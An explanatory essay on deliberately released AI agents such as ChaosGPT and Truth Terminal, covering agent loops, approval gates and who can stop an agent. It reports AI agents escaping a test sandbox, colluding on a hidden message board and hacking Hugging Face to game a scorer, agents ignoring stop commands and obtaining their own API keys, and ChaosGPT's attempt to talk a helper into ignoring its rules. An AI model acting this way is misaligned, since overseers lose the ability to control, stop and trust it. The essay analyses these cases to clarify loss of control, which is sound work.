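# Deliberately Released AI Agents and the Meaning of Loss of Control: ChaosGPT, Truth Terminal and Their Successors

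## What is a deliberately released agent, and how does release differ from escape?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out successive actions toward a goal. Most agents work on a task for someone who wants the result. Since 2023, a few people have instead set agents running with open-ended goals, sometimes with a social media account or money, and supervised them little or not at all. The best-known cases are ChaosGPT, whose user in 2023 gave it the goal of destroying humanity, and Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that acquired a cryptocurrency fortune in 2024. These are deliberate releases, in which someone purposely sets an agent to act in the real world with little or no intention of directing it afterwards. The agent's operator is the person or group that sets it running and holds its accounts, credentials or server.

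Deliberately released agents make it hard to say what "loss of control" over AI means. The phrase suggests that an AI got away from someone who was trying to control it. A released agent acts in the world with nobody steering it, which is much of what people fear when they use the phrase, but its operator never tried to control it and wanted it to run unsupervised. One could argue that no control was lost because the operator got what he asked for, or that his wishes don't help everyone else who has to deal with the agent. The answer depends largely on what the operator actually gave up, which depends on how these systems work.

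### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page or send a payment. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary computer program that carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This may repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool and control returns to the user.

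The prompt grows with each round, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Earlier agents kept their past results in a separate database and looked up the relevant ones. An agent needs some memory of this kind to pursue one goal for hours or days.

Codex hands control back at the end of each turn, but the two programs that made agents famous in the spring of 2023 did not have to. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released one of them. Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) reports that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could run an entire company. Nakajima's *babyagi* (2023) was more modest, with 105 lines of code. The user typed in an objective and a first task,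 and the script then ran what Nakajima described as an "infinite loop". It sent the first task on a list to the model together with the objective, stored the answer in a database, asked the model to propose new tasks based on that answer, reordered the list, and started again. His description includes no step where a person approves anything and no point where the work ends.

The first BabyAGI was nonetheless fairly harmless, because it "executed" tasks by writing more text. *BabyAGI*, a guide from LangChain, which makes a toolkit for linking prompts together, shows that without tools the program produces a sensible list of tasks but no concrete results. Other developers, including a team at LangChain, soon wrote versions that could act on the internet.

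Auto-GPT, which the Edinburgh developer Toran Bruce Richards published on 30 March 2023, had more tools. The April 2023 version of *Auto-GPT* could search the web, access popular websites, store files and keep both short-term and long-term memories. Suppose a user gives such a program the goal of building a following on Twitter. The model drafts a plan that starts with finding out which posts on some subject attract attention. It requests a web search, which the program runs before returning the results. The program saves a summary to memory, and the model selects writing a post as the next step. If the user has also supplied a posting tool and account credentials, the program publishes the post. The model then receives the outcome and selects another step.

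By default, Auto-GPT paused after each action and waited for the user. Typing "y" authorised the next command, "y" with a number authorised that many commands in a row, and "n" closed the program. This pause is an approval gate, a step at which a human must accept an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Users could remove the gate by switching to "continuous mode", but Richards and his collaborators advised against it, warning that the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize."

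### What an operator can hand over

The current user guide for AutoGPT, as the project now spells its name, still carries that warning, followed by the instruction to press Ctrl+C to end the program. A user who turns on continuous mode therefore no longer chooses the agent's actions but can still stop it with two keys. Calling agents "autonomous" tends to obscure this distinction. An operator can give away at least four separate things: the choice of actions, accounts, money, and the ability to stop the agent.

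Handing over an account means giving the agent credentials to post, send email or buy things. The operator usually opened the account and can change the password, and the platform can suspend it. If the agent pays with the operator's card, the operator can cancel the card. But payments from a cryptocurrency wallet require only a private key, a secret number, so whoever holds the key controls the money. An operator who sets up the wallet so that only the agent's program can read the key may be unable to recover the money, though he can still switch off the computer running the program.

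Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, make the same separation with four levels that rank agents by their independence from the people who launch them. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and shutting down the process or revoking the credentials stops the agent. A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost (E[R] ≥ C_op), which includes model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It is still tied to a particular host or account, so shutting down that one instance disables it, however much money it has. Agents become harder to stop only at Level 3, when they can set up new copies of themselves faster than others take them down. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own code and strategies as conditions change. Qu and colleagues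 describe this level as "launch-and-detach", because the system no longer needs its developer for anything. They think this could come soon, but they describe today's agents as mostly still "delegated programs" that run on resources a human provides.

An operator can therefore let an agent control its own actions, accounts and money while keeping the ability to stop it. Stopping the agent prevents further actions, but it does not reverse a cryptocurrency payment or make people forget a post. An operator who is not watching the agent will also not know when to stop it.

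An operator has unused control if they can stop or redirect an agent but do not. Relinquishment is voluntarily giving up that ability, for example by destroying the only credentials for the server on which the agent runs. An outsider who watches the agent post and trade may be unable to tell which has happened. Even after the operator relinquishes control, other parties can often stop the agent. Auto-GPT in 2023 could do nothing without a paid OpenAI account, so OpenAI could have halted any copy of it by refusing the user's key. A company that rents out servers can similarly stop the agents that run on them.

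### Delegation, misuse and escape

Many people now leave agents to work alone for long stretches without releasing them. This is ordinary delegation. OpenAI's dots, personal assistants that keep working between conversations, are a mass-market example. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users connect the apps, choose what the dot may do on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, the dot notices that the price of a television has fallen since the user bought it. It checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

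This still counts as delegation when the user does not approve each step. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and small-team plans. An automated classifier now checks each action, so the user no longer has to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. When the company slipped one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so many who routinely approved individual commands were still steering the work. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found a similar pattern among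 experienced users. They let the agent run without approving each step, and they interrupt it more often when something looks odd.

These users all want a particular result and expect to come back for it, whereas the operator of a released agent may want only to see what happens. The distinction is not sharp. A person can give an agent a task, lose interest, and leave the program running on a rented server for months. The agent is then as unsupervised as any released one, although nobody decided to release it.

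Misuse depends on what the operator wants done to other people. A fraudster who has an agent write and send deceptive emails, and who collects the proceeds, is directing the agent toward a harm he intends. Kahn listed cyberattacks, fraud schemes and misinformation among the possible uses of Auto-GPT and similar agents within weeks of their appearance. In a plain case of misuse, the operator controls the agent, and it does harm because it follows his direction. Misuse can overlap with release, since someone may give an agent a malicious goal and then leave it to act on its own. ChaosGPT arguably belongs to both categories.

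An escape happens when an agent gets past limits that its operator meant to keep in force. The clearest example so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had lowered some safeguards so that the agents would perform at their full ability, but it had not meant them to attack real systems. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service. The agents found weaknesses in that service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

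Staff from the evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway.

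Nobody at OpenAI wanted this escape. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". The episode also shows that an escape can last for weeks in a company that has the means to end it. One team had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand their significance. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity.

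An agent escapes when it gets past limits its operator meant to enforce, as OpenAI's agents did, whereas the operator of a released agent has deliberately left most limits out. The ability to stop the agent does not separate the two cases. OpenAI could end its runs, and did so once it noticed, much as a user of Auto-GPT could press Ctrl+C. A released agent can also escape, by getting past a limit its operator kept. For example, an operator might let an agent post anything but mean to keep it on one server. If the agent copies itself to another server, it has escaped.

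These distinctions matter to forecasters who ask whether an AI "loss of control" will occur by some date. They must write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the question ends in YES or NO, and those rules have to cover agents that people release on purpose. If every released agent counts, anyone with a laptop can bring about a YES in an afternoon. If none counts, the question could end in NO while a released agent does serious damage and nobody can shut it down. A rule that depends on the operator's intention is hard to apply, because often only the operator knows what that intention was. The operator may present a release as an escape to gain publicity, or an escape as a release to avoid embarrassment.

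## What did ChaosGPT do, and who could have stopped it?

ChaosGPT was a copy of Auto-GPT that an anonymous person modified and ran in April 2023, less than a week after Toran Bruce Richards published the original. On 5 April a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of the run titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". The video had more than 119,000 views in its first week, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet trends. Nearly everything known about the case comes from this video, a second one, and a Twitter account linked from the first. The operator chose what to film and post, so the record is incomplete.

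The operator gave the program a name, a one-line character ("destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI") and five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. IFLScience reproduces the one-sentence explanation the operator gave for each goal, such as that the AI regarded humans as a threat to its survival or that it enjoyed causing chaos. *ChaosGPT*, a post on the discussion site Scanalyst, notes that a human wrote only these parts and that the AI generated the rest of the session. But these parts already included the villain's motives, so ChaosGPT was elaborating on a role the operator had written when it later announced its contempt for humanity.

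ChaosGPT's operator ran it in continuous mode, which skipped Auto-GPT's usual approval step and took one extra word in the start command to turn on. A user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI, copied the project's warning about the mode into the thread *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*. Journalists described the mode as running until the AI achieved its goals. Since ChaosGPT had no prospect of destroying humanity, in practice it would run until something interrupted it.

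### The recorded run

The first video lasts about 25 minutes. Futurism reports that the program could browse the internet, read and write files, run code and communicate with other GPT agents. It first wrote that it needed to "find the most destructive weapons available to humans". Its plan was to search Google for such weapons, write an article about the results, and work out how to use the weapons in its long-term planning. Auto-GPT also has the model criticise its own plans, and here the criticism was that it would need help from other GPT systems.

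The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Koebler's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), published by the news site Vice on 7 April, describes the next step in the video, in which ChaosGPT proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* gives more of ChaosGPT's reasoning, which was that it would need power to get such a weapon, would need to manipulate people to get power, and could do so legally on Twitter.

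ChaosGPT also started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 and asked it to research weapons. The helper answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google itself. In Koebler's account, ChaosGPT decided to tweet before this exchange, but in IFLScience's it turned to Twitter afterward, which makes the tweets look more like a considered fallback.

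The Twitter account posted twice on 5 April. One tweet named the Tsar Bomba and included the question "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" The other called for the elimination of humanity and ended "I, for one, am committed to doing so." After a week, Know Your Meme counted a little over 160 likes for the tweet about the bomb and 400 for the other. The account had 19 followers when Koebler wrote about it. It is unclear how the text got from the program to Twitter. Futurism and The Decoder do not list posting among the program's tools, so the operator presumably added a way to post, gave the program credentials to use through its own code, or pasted the tweets in by hand.

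A second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", followed within days. According to Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*, ChaosGPT now noted that it might lack the power and resources to destroy humanity, and it turned to manipulation as a more achievable goal. It planned to research manipulation techniques and answer replies to its tweets in ways that would win supporters. It also planned to conceal its true intentions, but then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with the hashtags #Domination and #Control. It told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward under its rule. According to Know Your Meme, it began trying to recruit internet personalities on 9 April.

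The account had about 2,600 followers when Vice wrote its second article, over 7,000 when IFLScience covered it, and 9,778 on 14 April, when the Scanalyst post listed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as a follower. Several news sites had written about ChaosGPT by then, which probably explains the growth better than its skill at manipulation. When the second Vice article came out, most of the account's tweets were getting fewer than a hundred likes.

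How ChaosGPT ended is poorly documented. Its Twitter account was still active on 14 April. A participant in a thread titled *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's developer forum mentioned that Twitter had banned it, but gave no date or official reason. None of these sources records when the operator shut the program down, or whether it was still running when Twitter banned the account.

### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4?

Sources disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, which the program reached through OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets outside software query the company's models. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread thought it was mostly GPT-4. IFLScience repeats Auto-GPT's slogan, "driven by GPT-4", but this described Auto-GPT in general and is weak evidence about this run.

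The April 2023 description of *Auto-GPT* lists GPT-4 for generating text and GPT-3.5 for summarising files, and AutoGPT's later guide includes switches that restrict the program to one or the other. Viewers of a run on the default settings could easily have named different models. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description specified only a modified Auto-GPT that used OpenAI's official API. There is good evidence that an OpenAI model produced the main agent's output and that the helper used GPT-3.5, but not enough to establish which model the main agent used. In either case, each new step required an answer from OpenAI's servers.

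### Who could have stopped it

| Party | What it could do | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Press Ctrl+C, turn off the computer, or stop paying OpenAI | Saved files and existing tweets |
| OpenAI | Cancel the operator's API key | A program that could not produce another step without a new key or a different model |
| Twitter | Suspend the account | A running program that could no longer post there |
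| Auto-GPT's developers | Nothing, once the operator had the code | The whole system |

Either its operator or OpenAI could have shut ChaosGPT down at any time, and Twitter could have stopped it from tweeting.

The operator had the most direct control. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread said that anyone could run such an agent at home and that "when the laptop is off, the whole thing stops." The participant thought the agent's memory would disappear too, which is doubtful because Auto-GPT saved files, but restarting with those files would still have required the operator. Somebody also recorded the program's screen and posted two videos, so the operator seems to have followed it fairly closely and may well have been watching throughout.

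OpenAI could have stopped the program by cutting off its access to the company's API. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a LessWrong post from the same month, called the API a "stop button". The commenter argued that even if a later version of Auto-GPT broke into a supercomputer cluster, OpenAI could still shut it down by banning it, unless the agent also broke into OpenAI. A ban would not stop an agent built on a model that anyone can download.

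To use it, though, OpenAI would have had to find the right customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured agent that floods an outside service with millions of queries an hour, where the service can detect the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it. OpenAI was better placed because every prompt went through its servers, presumably including the name ChaosGPT. A banned operator could have opened a new account or switched to another model, and commenters on the LessWrong post *On AutoGPT* were already discussing the leaked weights of Meta's LLaMA. Nothing in these accounts indicates that OpenAI cancelled the key.

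One of those commenters had written a "kill switch" for Auto-GPT and proposed adding it to the program. Another replied that the harder problem would be an agent that found and removed the switch. In ChaosGPT's case the more immediate problem was the operator, who had the source code and could have deleted the switch.

### An extreme goal and a weak agent

ChaosGPT had about the worst goal a person could write, but it achieved only some Google searches and a rude Twitter account. It could do no worse than tweet about dangerous weapons. *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, judged that it lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate them.

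OpenAI had recently commissioned a more careful test of related abilities, described in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The centre put the model in a simple loop, much like Auto-GPT's, in which it could run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The model was ineffective at replicating on its own, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. These results were preliminary. The centre could not fine-tune the model for the tasks and did not test the final version.

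Hobbyists had similar experiences. One LessWrong commenter spent several days using BabyAGI and Auto-GPT and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful planning out of them, even for jobs like writing a series of blog posts. The programs drifted off track unless a person constantly corrected them. Another commenter, who had watched the ChaosGPT video, wrote that the agent "just meandered around" its objective and did even worse than they had expected.

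Those were the limits of models in 2023, so ChaosGPT's failure is very poor evidence about what current agents, like those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, would do with the same five goals.

### Malicious use or a stunt?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses ChaosGPT as an example of malicious use, in a section on people who unleash AI agents. Hendrycks and his colleagues think a more sophisticated version could cause mass destruction even without instructions to harm anyone, and they expect that some people will want to release one. Some may want revenge after losing their livelihoods to automation, while others may believe that AI should succeed humanity or that AIs deserve freedom. Once an AI can cause severe harm, a single user asking for it is enough, a problem that the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, calls the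 "unilateralist's curse". Hendrycks and his colleagues treat ChaosGPT itself as only a warning, since it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

Their claim that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters" is doubtful, though *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety research, makes a similar one. The only visible attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards was the exchange with the helper agent, and it failed. The main model did play a genocidal character, which might count as getting around a filter, but this produced only information about a famous bomb, taken from a news article, and some menacing tweets.

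Calling the case malicious use also assumes that the operator meant harm. The safety chapter by Kenton, Krakovna, Rieser and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describes ChaosGPT as "perhaps intended as a joke" but, a few lines later, attributes its behaviour to "the malicious user". *Who Owns This Agent?* separates benign operators, who cause harm unintentionally, from malicious ones, who deploy an agent to cause it. An anonymous person who types "destroy humanity" for an audience on YouTube is hard to place in either group.

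Many people on OpenAI's forum thought ChaosGPT was a stunt. They called it clickbait and a joke, and compared the program to a troll bot. One suggested that it made all the classic villain's mistakes because its training text was full of film and cartoon villains. The evidence mostly supports them, since the operator gave the video a sensational title and the program broadcast the intentions it was supposedly hiding. Another participant asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?", and nobody outside could be sure. Other people were also suspicious of such demonstrations that spring. A LessWrong thread was titled *"GPT agents" are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?*, and a commenter there wondered if "fake" meant exaggerating how likely the agents were to succeed. ChaosGPT's first video does little of that, as it shows the agent failing to persuade even its own helper.

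The sceptics have the better account of this case, but a joke can still be a deliberate release. If the agent had been able to act on its goals, the operator's joking intent would not have protected anyone. That possibility alarmed some readers on LessWrong. One had been imagining elaborate disasters in which an AI deceives its makers, and now realised that "some idiot" could simply build a "ChaosGPT-5" and tell it to destroy the world. Another wanted the author prosecuted. A third thought existing law already covered such cases to the extent that they were dangerous, just as it covers someone who recklessly rolls a boulder down a hill. On that view ChaosGPT's operator had little to fear, because the agent posed so little danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quoted in the Auto-GPT thread, was glad that people were building such agents early, so that anything that could go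 wrong would go wrong while the damage was "relatively contained".

### Harmful goals and loss of control

ChaosGPT looked for weapons because its operator, whether malicious or joking, had told it to destroy humanity. Kenton and colleagues call such a cause "exogenous" because it comes from outside the system, in this case from the user. They contrast ChaosGPT with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became hostile to a student who had published a way around its restrictions. Bing Chat told him that it would probably put its own survival above his, and this hostility arose mainly within the system. OpenAI presumably did not want its model to act as ChaosGPT, so the model departed from its developer's wishes while doing what its operator asked.

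ChaosGPT would have had to escape to be out of its operator's control. For example, it might have kept running after the operator pressed Ctrl+C, because it had already copied itself to a rented server and obtained its own API key, or it might have started sending emails after the operator restricted it to Twitter. Agents with much more ordinary goals have since done similar things, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects users' reports of such incidents. In one, an agent that was supposed to fetch a verification code ignored repeated commands to stop, opened an email inbox using the user's address, and began getting an API key for itself. In another, a coding agent published malicious software packages to a public registry and kept acting after its user told it to stop. The user could not remove the packages because of login problems the agent had created.

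Experiments also show that control can fail during a legitimate task. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents on solvable, legitimate tasks with constraints on what they were allowed to do. The agents committed substantial violations when those constraints had degraded over a long run and an unsafe action was available. Neither condition was enough by itself. ChaosGPT was nearly the reverse case, since it had a terrible goal but, as far as anyone knows, never resisted its operator.

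The two problems can still occur in one agent. ChaosGPT's fifth goal was to attain immortality, and a capable agent pursuing that goal would have a reason to stop its operator from closing the program. It would then be obeying its original instruction while refusing every later one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists intentional malicious use as a possible cause of irreversible loss of control, and warns that some operators may deliberately deploy AI systems that try to preserve themselves. ChaosGPT's operator wrote such a goal into a prompt, but the published accounts of the two videos mention no attempt by the agent to copy itself, get its own API key or keep the operator from shutting it down.

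## How much did Truth Terminal decide, and who controlled its money?

Truth Terminal had no definite goal, unlike ChaosGPT, which had a genocidal goal but no money and a small audience. By January 2025, Truth Terminal's wallet held tokens with a quoted value of $43 million, and its posts could move the price of a cryptocurrency. Crypto traders called it the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, operated the bot. He watched its posts, chose what it replied to and controlled its wallet. He has also said that the bot persuaded him to act on its behalf, which makes the case harder to classify.

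### From two chatbots to a memecoin

Ayrey began on 19 March 2024 with a website called Infinite Backrooms, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The site published conversations between two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, with no person taking part. According to a 2025 profile of Ayrey in Pirate Wires, he prompted one copy with themes like self-awareness and consciousness. He prompted the other to simulate a computer, which took it out of its usual role as a helpful assistant. The pair produced some 9,000 conversations, and in one they invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene photograph that people had used on the early web to shock one another. Ayrey thought the idea would spread well, and in April he published a mock-academic paper about it with Claude as co-author.

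He then wanted a model that imitated him so that it could keep talking to Claude indefinitely. He took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on his conversations with Claude. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that perhaps 500 megabytes of text had been enough for the model to absorb his way of thinking. But a mistake in his code filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model resembled the attention-seeking teenager Ayrey had once been on internet forums. It also wrote that it did not want to be deleted and wanted to get onto other computers.

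Ayrey gave this model an account on X, probably in June 2024. Blockworks gives the date as 17 June, and Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* also has it posting that month, though Pirate Wires dates the account to July. Marc Andreessen, who had followed ChaosGPT's account the year before, was among the first few dozen followers. On 8 July he posted "FREE @truth_terminal". According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, the bot replied in a series of posts that it could use money for a processor of its own, "AI tunings", financial security and a token of appreciation for its creator. It shared a bitcoin address, and on 9 July Andreessen sent about $50,000.

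For three months Truth Terminal kept posting about goatse and promised to write a "Goatseus Maximus" into existence. On 10 October an anonymous person launched a memecoin with that name and the ticker GOAT on pump.fun, a site where anyone can create one. Memecoins are cryptocurrency tokens based on a joke or trend, and their prices depend almost entirely on attention. The creator tagged Truth Terminal, which endorsed the token. An X user then asked the bot for an address on Solana, the payment network where GOAT traded. The bot posted one, and strangers sent it about 1.93 million GOAT.

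The story spread in a garbled form. On 15 October, an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had given an AI agent money to help it "escape into the wild" and that the agent had now "spawned" a coin worth $150 million. GOAT's value doubled by the end of the day. Some people who shared the post believed the bot had created the coin, and Ayrey had to explain that someone else had.

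### The value of the wallet

GOAT was the first gift, and within two weeks of its launch people had sent the bot more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the address, where traders inspecting the bot's holdings would see the coin's name. The wallet's quoted value rose quickly. The first estimate below is from *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) by Arkham, a company that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and the second is from the philosopher Seth Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024). The others are from CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto*, All Global News' *Truth Terminal* and a report on CryptoRank.

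| Date | Quoted value | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | About $656,000 | GOAT worth $635,000, plus other memecoins | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | About $1 million | GOAT alone, at $0.52 each | Lazar |
| 23 October 2024 | Nearly $10 million | The wallet | CryptoSlate |
| December 2024 | About $37.5 million | The wallet | All Global News |
| January 2025 | $43 million | More than 500 kinds of token | CryptoRank |

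Truth Terminal's GOAT holding was too small to account for the jump between 20 and 23 October. Even at $0.85, the coin's highest price that week, 1.93 million GOAT were worth about $1.6 million. Most of the rest must have been other gifts, and one of them shows how unreliable such valuations can be. Fans searching the Infinite Backrooms transcripts found an outline for a coin called SCOOP, with half the tokens reserved for its inventor. Somebody promptly launched SCOOP and sent the reserved share to Truth Terminal. Blockworks reported that these tokens were worth over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

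A figure like that is the number of tokens multiplied by the price of the latest trade, which may have been a small one. Many memecoins trade against a pool that contains some of the token and some money, and selling tokens into the pool lowers their price. In the most common design, the exchange sets the price so that the quantity of tokens, x, times the quantity of money, y, stays constant. Someone who sells s tokens into the pool therefore receives ys/(x + s) before fees, which is less than the tokens' quoted value of ys/x.

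Suppose the pool holds 10 million tokens and $1 million, which makes the price $0.10. A holder of another 10 million tokens has $1 million on paper. If she sells them all, she gets $500,000 and the price drops to $0.025. A holder of 100 million tokens has $10 million on paper and would get about $909,000. No seller can take out more money than the pool contains. New buyers might add some, but the news that Truth Terminal was selling would be unlikely to attract them, since its attention was the main reason for owning many of these coins. The CryptoRank report concluded that the bot's holdings could not be turned into cash quickly "without essentially killing the projects."

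The GOAT was easier to sell. Blockworks estimated that Ayrey and his bot together held only about 0.3% of the supply, and Lazar thought that by late October enough people were trading the token for Truth Terminal to sell much of its share without moving the price. So the bot was probably worth several hundred thousand dollars that month in a fairly ordinary sense. Reports that winter that it was worth tens of millions are much more doubtful.

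Truth Terminal's millions were gifts from people who mostly hoped to be noticed. They were not a return on Andreessen's grant, although the headline of ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) says the AI "Turned $50,000 into Millions".

### Who wrote, chose, approved and paid

Some descriptions of Truth Terminal leave Ayrey out. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the web page for an episode of their podcast, calls it an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its posts independently, and says Andreessen's money sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, says the bot manages its account "without human involvement". But a week before the podcast, Andreessen had called the payment an unconditional research grant to the bot "and its creator", which makes Ayrey one of the recipients. Protos argues that Andreessen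 knew he was funding a human and that both men played up the story for their audience.

The claim that Truth Terminal was autonomous is strongest for its writing. In October 2024, Ayrey said that it "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not put messages into its prompts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. There is no good evidence that he was lying, but he still had a lot of influence over what the model wrote. He had selected its training data, and he had shown it his paper on the goatse religion before it took up the subject on X. According to Lazar, the bot saw a limited stream of other people's posts, with some replies and private messages, and Ayrey chose which posts it replied to.

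Ayrey also sometimes talked to the bot in public. On 23 October, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked the bot whether it would like a wallet. Ayrey told the bot about Armstrong's standing in the industry and asked if it would consider the proposal. The operator was supplying the facts for a decision about money, though this was not a hidden instruction.

Ayrey selected among drafts too. A language model's output is partly random, so one prompt can produce many different texts. A person can generate several continuations, or branches, keep one, and generate several more from there. Ayrey told Agnew that the bot worked this way. "I select branches", he said, and he described steering toward whatever was new. He did not say how many drafts he threw away or whether every post went through this process.

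The more drafts an editor can choose from, the more influence the editor has over what gets published. If a model writes a certain kind of post with probability p, then at least one of k independent drafts will be of that kind with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one draft in twenty recommends a particular coin. A batch of ten drafts will then contain at least one such recommendation about 40% of the time. An editor who always picks it when it appears will publish recommendations eight times as often as one who always publishes the first draft, even though the model wrote every word. Ayrey's statement about authorship may well be true, but it is weak evidence of who decided what the account published.

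Sources conflict on whether Ayrey approved posts before they appeared. Blockworks says he did. If so, Truth Terminal had the kind of human approval step that ChaosGPT's operator had switched off. DL News describes looser oversight. It says Ayrey monitored the account in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist" and had deleted only two posts after they had gone out, both showing the original goatse photograph. But Ayrey also mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", so he filtered at least some posts beforehand. Perhaps the arrangement changed as the account grew. The small number of deletions is weak evidence that he rarely intervened, because rejecting bad drafts beforehand would have left him little to delete.

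Blockworks suspected that Ayrey had nudged the bot toward Andreessen, since hundreds of other people had been pestering it with their own schemes. Andreessen approached the bot first, which makes this less likely. It is less clear whether Ayrey influenced the bot's endorsement of GOAT. The Information reports that the bot promoted the coin "unprompted" by Ayrey. But Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something like a coin, and if he was choosing which posts the bot answered, he probably reviewed the post that tagged it about GOAT.

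It is much clearer who controlled the money. Truth Terminal had no private key, so it could not sign a payment. It could post a wallet address, but that takes no more authority than telling someone a bank account number. Ayrey confirmed in July that he had created the bitcoin wallet, and DL News concluded that he had apparently created the second one too. In October he announced that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or a similar legal entity. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* has the fullest version of this statement, in which he said he would leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. He also said he had not traded his own 1.25 million GOAT since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair.

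The bot's own output was consistent with his account on this point. It wrote to Armstrong, "I have no personal autonomy because I have no wallet," and requested help setting one up.

By December the arrangement seems to have been stricter. All Global News reports that Ayrey could not withdraw the grant money alone, because any withdrawal needed both his approval and that of a "Truth Terminal council". This would still let Ayrey veto any withdrawal, and it would not give the model a key.

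Protos noted that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. He was therefore a much more active operator than the phrase "AI millionaire" implies, and probably more active than whoever ran ChaosGPT. Truth Terminal still counts as a deliberate release because Ayrey gave it an open-ended character, put it before the public and let it develop in ways he had not planned, though he supervised it more closely than is usual in such cases.

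### A typo, a hack and a private sale

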